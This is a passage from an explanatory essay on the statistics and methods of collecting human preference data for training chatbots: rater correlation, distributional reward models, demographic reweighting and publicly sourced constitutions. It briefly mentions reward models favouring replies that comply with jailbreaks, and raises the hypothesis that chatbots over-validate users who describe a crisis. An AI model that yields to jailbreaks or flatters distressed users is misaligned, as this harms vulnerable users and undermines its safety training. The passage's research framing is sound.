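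Ratings from people who work for the same vendor may also be correlated. In a workforce of 1,000 people divided into clusters of 200, a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster would reduce the effective sample size, counting only random variation, to about 48. The correlation makes the result less precise but doesn't change the average shift of 3 points.

This is only a hypothesis. The evidence that such work causes distress comes mainly from people who moderate violent or abusive content, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge little direct evidence about preference ranking. They propose testing whether publicly available models are especially quick to validate users who describe a crisis or a loss. But a company might have designed its chatbot to respond this way, so a positive result would not establish the cause. Companies could run a better test by checking their own records for whether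 a rater's choices drift over a session or after a run of distressing prompts.

### Modelling the spread of preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose replacing the single score for each response with a distribution of possible scores. If some raters love a response and others hate it, an ordinary reward model may give it the same middling score as a response that everybody finds acceptable. A distributional model can distinguish the two by giving the divisive response a wider spread. A cautious developer can then train the chatbot to avoid responses with a wide spread, even if their average score is high.

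They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The distributional model detected the conflict without data on which instructions each rater had followed. Penalising uncertain scores also greatly reduced how often the reward model preferred responses that complied with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

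The experiment shows that the method can detect a conflict between two sets of instructions, but differences between demographic groups may be smaller and harder to find. The estimated spread also describes only the raters in the pool. In the earlier example, a pool that is 80 percent group 1 would reveal that people disagree about response A, but in the wrong proportions, and a pool with nobody from group 2 would not reveal the disagreement. Somebody must still decide what to do about a disputed response. Avoiding it protects people who would strongly dislike it but withholds it from those who would benefit, as with the information about Pell Grants.

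### Reweighting the comparisons

If the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, it can reweight the comparisons to match the population's proportions. In the pool that is 80 percent group 1, each group 1 comparison would get a weight of 0.625 and each group 2 comparison a weight of 2.5. The share for A would fall from 76 to 55 percent and the score gap from 1.15 to 0.20, provided the volunteers judge as other members of their group do.

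The 2022 pools would have been hard to repair by weighting. None of Anthropic's 28 select workers was over 54, so no weight could represent people above that age. Two of the 115 general workers were 65 or older. If that age group made up a fifth of the target population, each of the two would need a weight of about 11.5, and their tastes would represent those of everyone 65 or older.

Ouyang and colleagues suggest using weights differently, to give members of a minority more influence when a response mainly affects that minority. These weights deliberately depart from the population's proportions, so the developer has to justify them on moral grounds and can't present the result as what the public prefers.

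They also suggest training models that can adopt the preferences of a particular group. Elle tested a simple version of this by adding a description of a group to the prompt, for instance that the respondent was born female. This hardly improved the match between the reward models' scores and that group's opinions. Developers who want a reward model for each group will probably need comparisons from raters in each group.

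### Asking the public for principles

Another approach is to ask the public for general rules and let a model apply them. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model judges responses against a written list of principles, called a constitution, and the developer trains on those judgements. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) took the principles from the public in *Collective Constitutional AI*. According to *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write such constitutions, Huang and colleagues collected proposed guidelines through a voting system, selected some based on the votes, and rewrote these as principles before training and evaluating a model.

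*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of AI training, reports that the model with the public constitution performed at least as well as the one with Anthropic's original constitution. Chalkidis thinks that a disability-rights principle Anthropic added for Claude 3 most likely came from the public constitution project.

But good performance doesn't show that the participants represented the public. If they were volunteers, any margin of error on support for a guideline would depend on a model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also points out that choosing principles by vote is a form of majority rule, so a minority can lose, as it does in a pooled reward model.

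The method replaces some of the influence of prolific crowdworkers with other people's judgement. Four of the researchers turned the public's statements into the final principles, and grouping or rewording a statement can change what it requires. The model then interprets the principles when it compares responses. According to *C3AI*, as of early 2025 nobody had investigated how closely a trained model follows any given principle in its constitution. Still, outsiders can read and dispute published principles more easily than thousands of anonymous choices.

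Developers who want direct comparisons from a population can recruit more people and ask each for fewer comparisons. If 1,000 people were drawn at random, all responded, and each made ten comparisons, the margin of error on how often the population chooses the longer response would be about 1.4 points, using the same variances as before. The earlier example also had 10,000 comparisons, but 20 people supplied most of them and the margin was 6.2 points. In practice many people would refuse, so even this sample would need a model of who responds.
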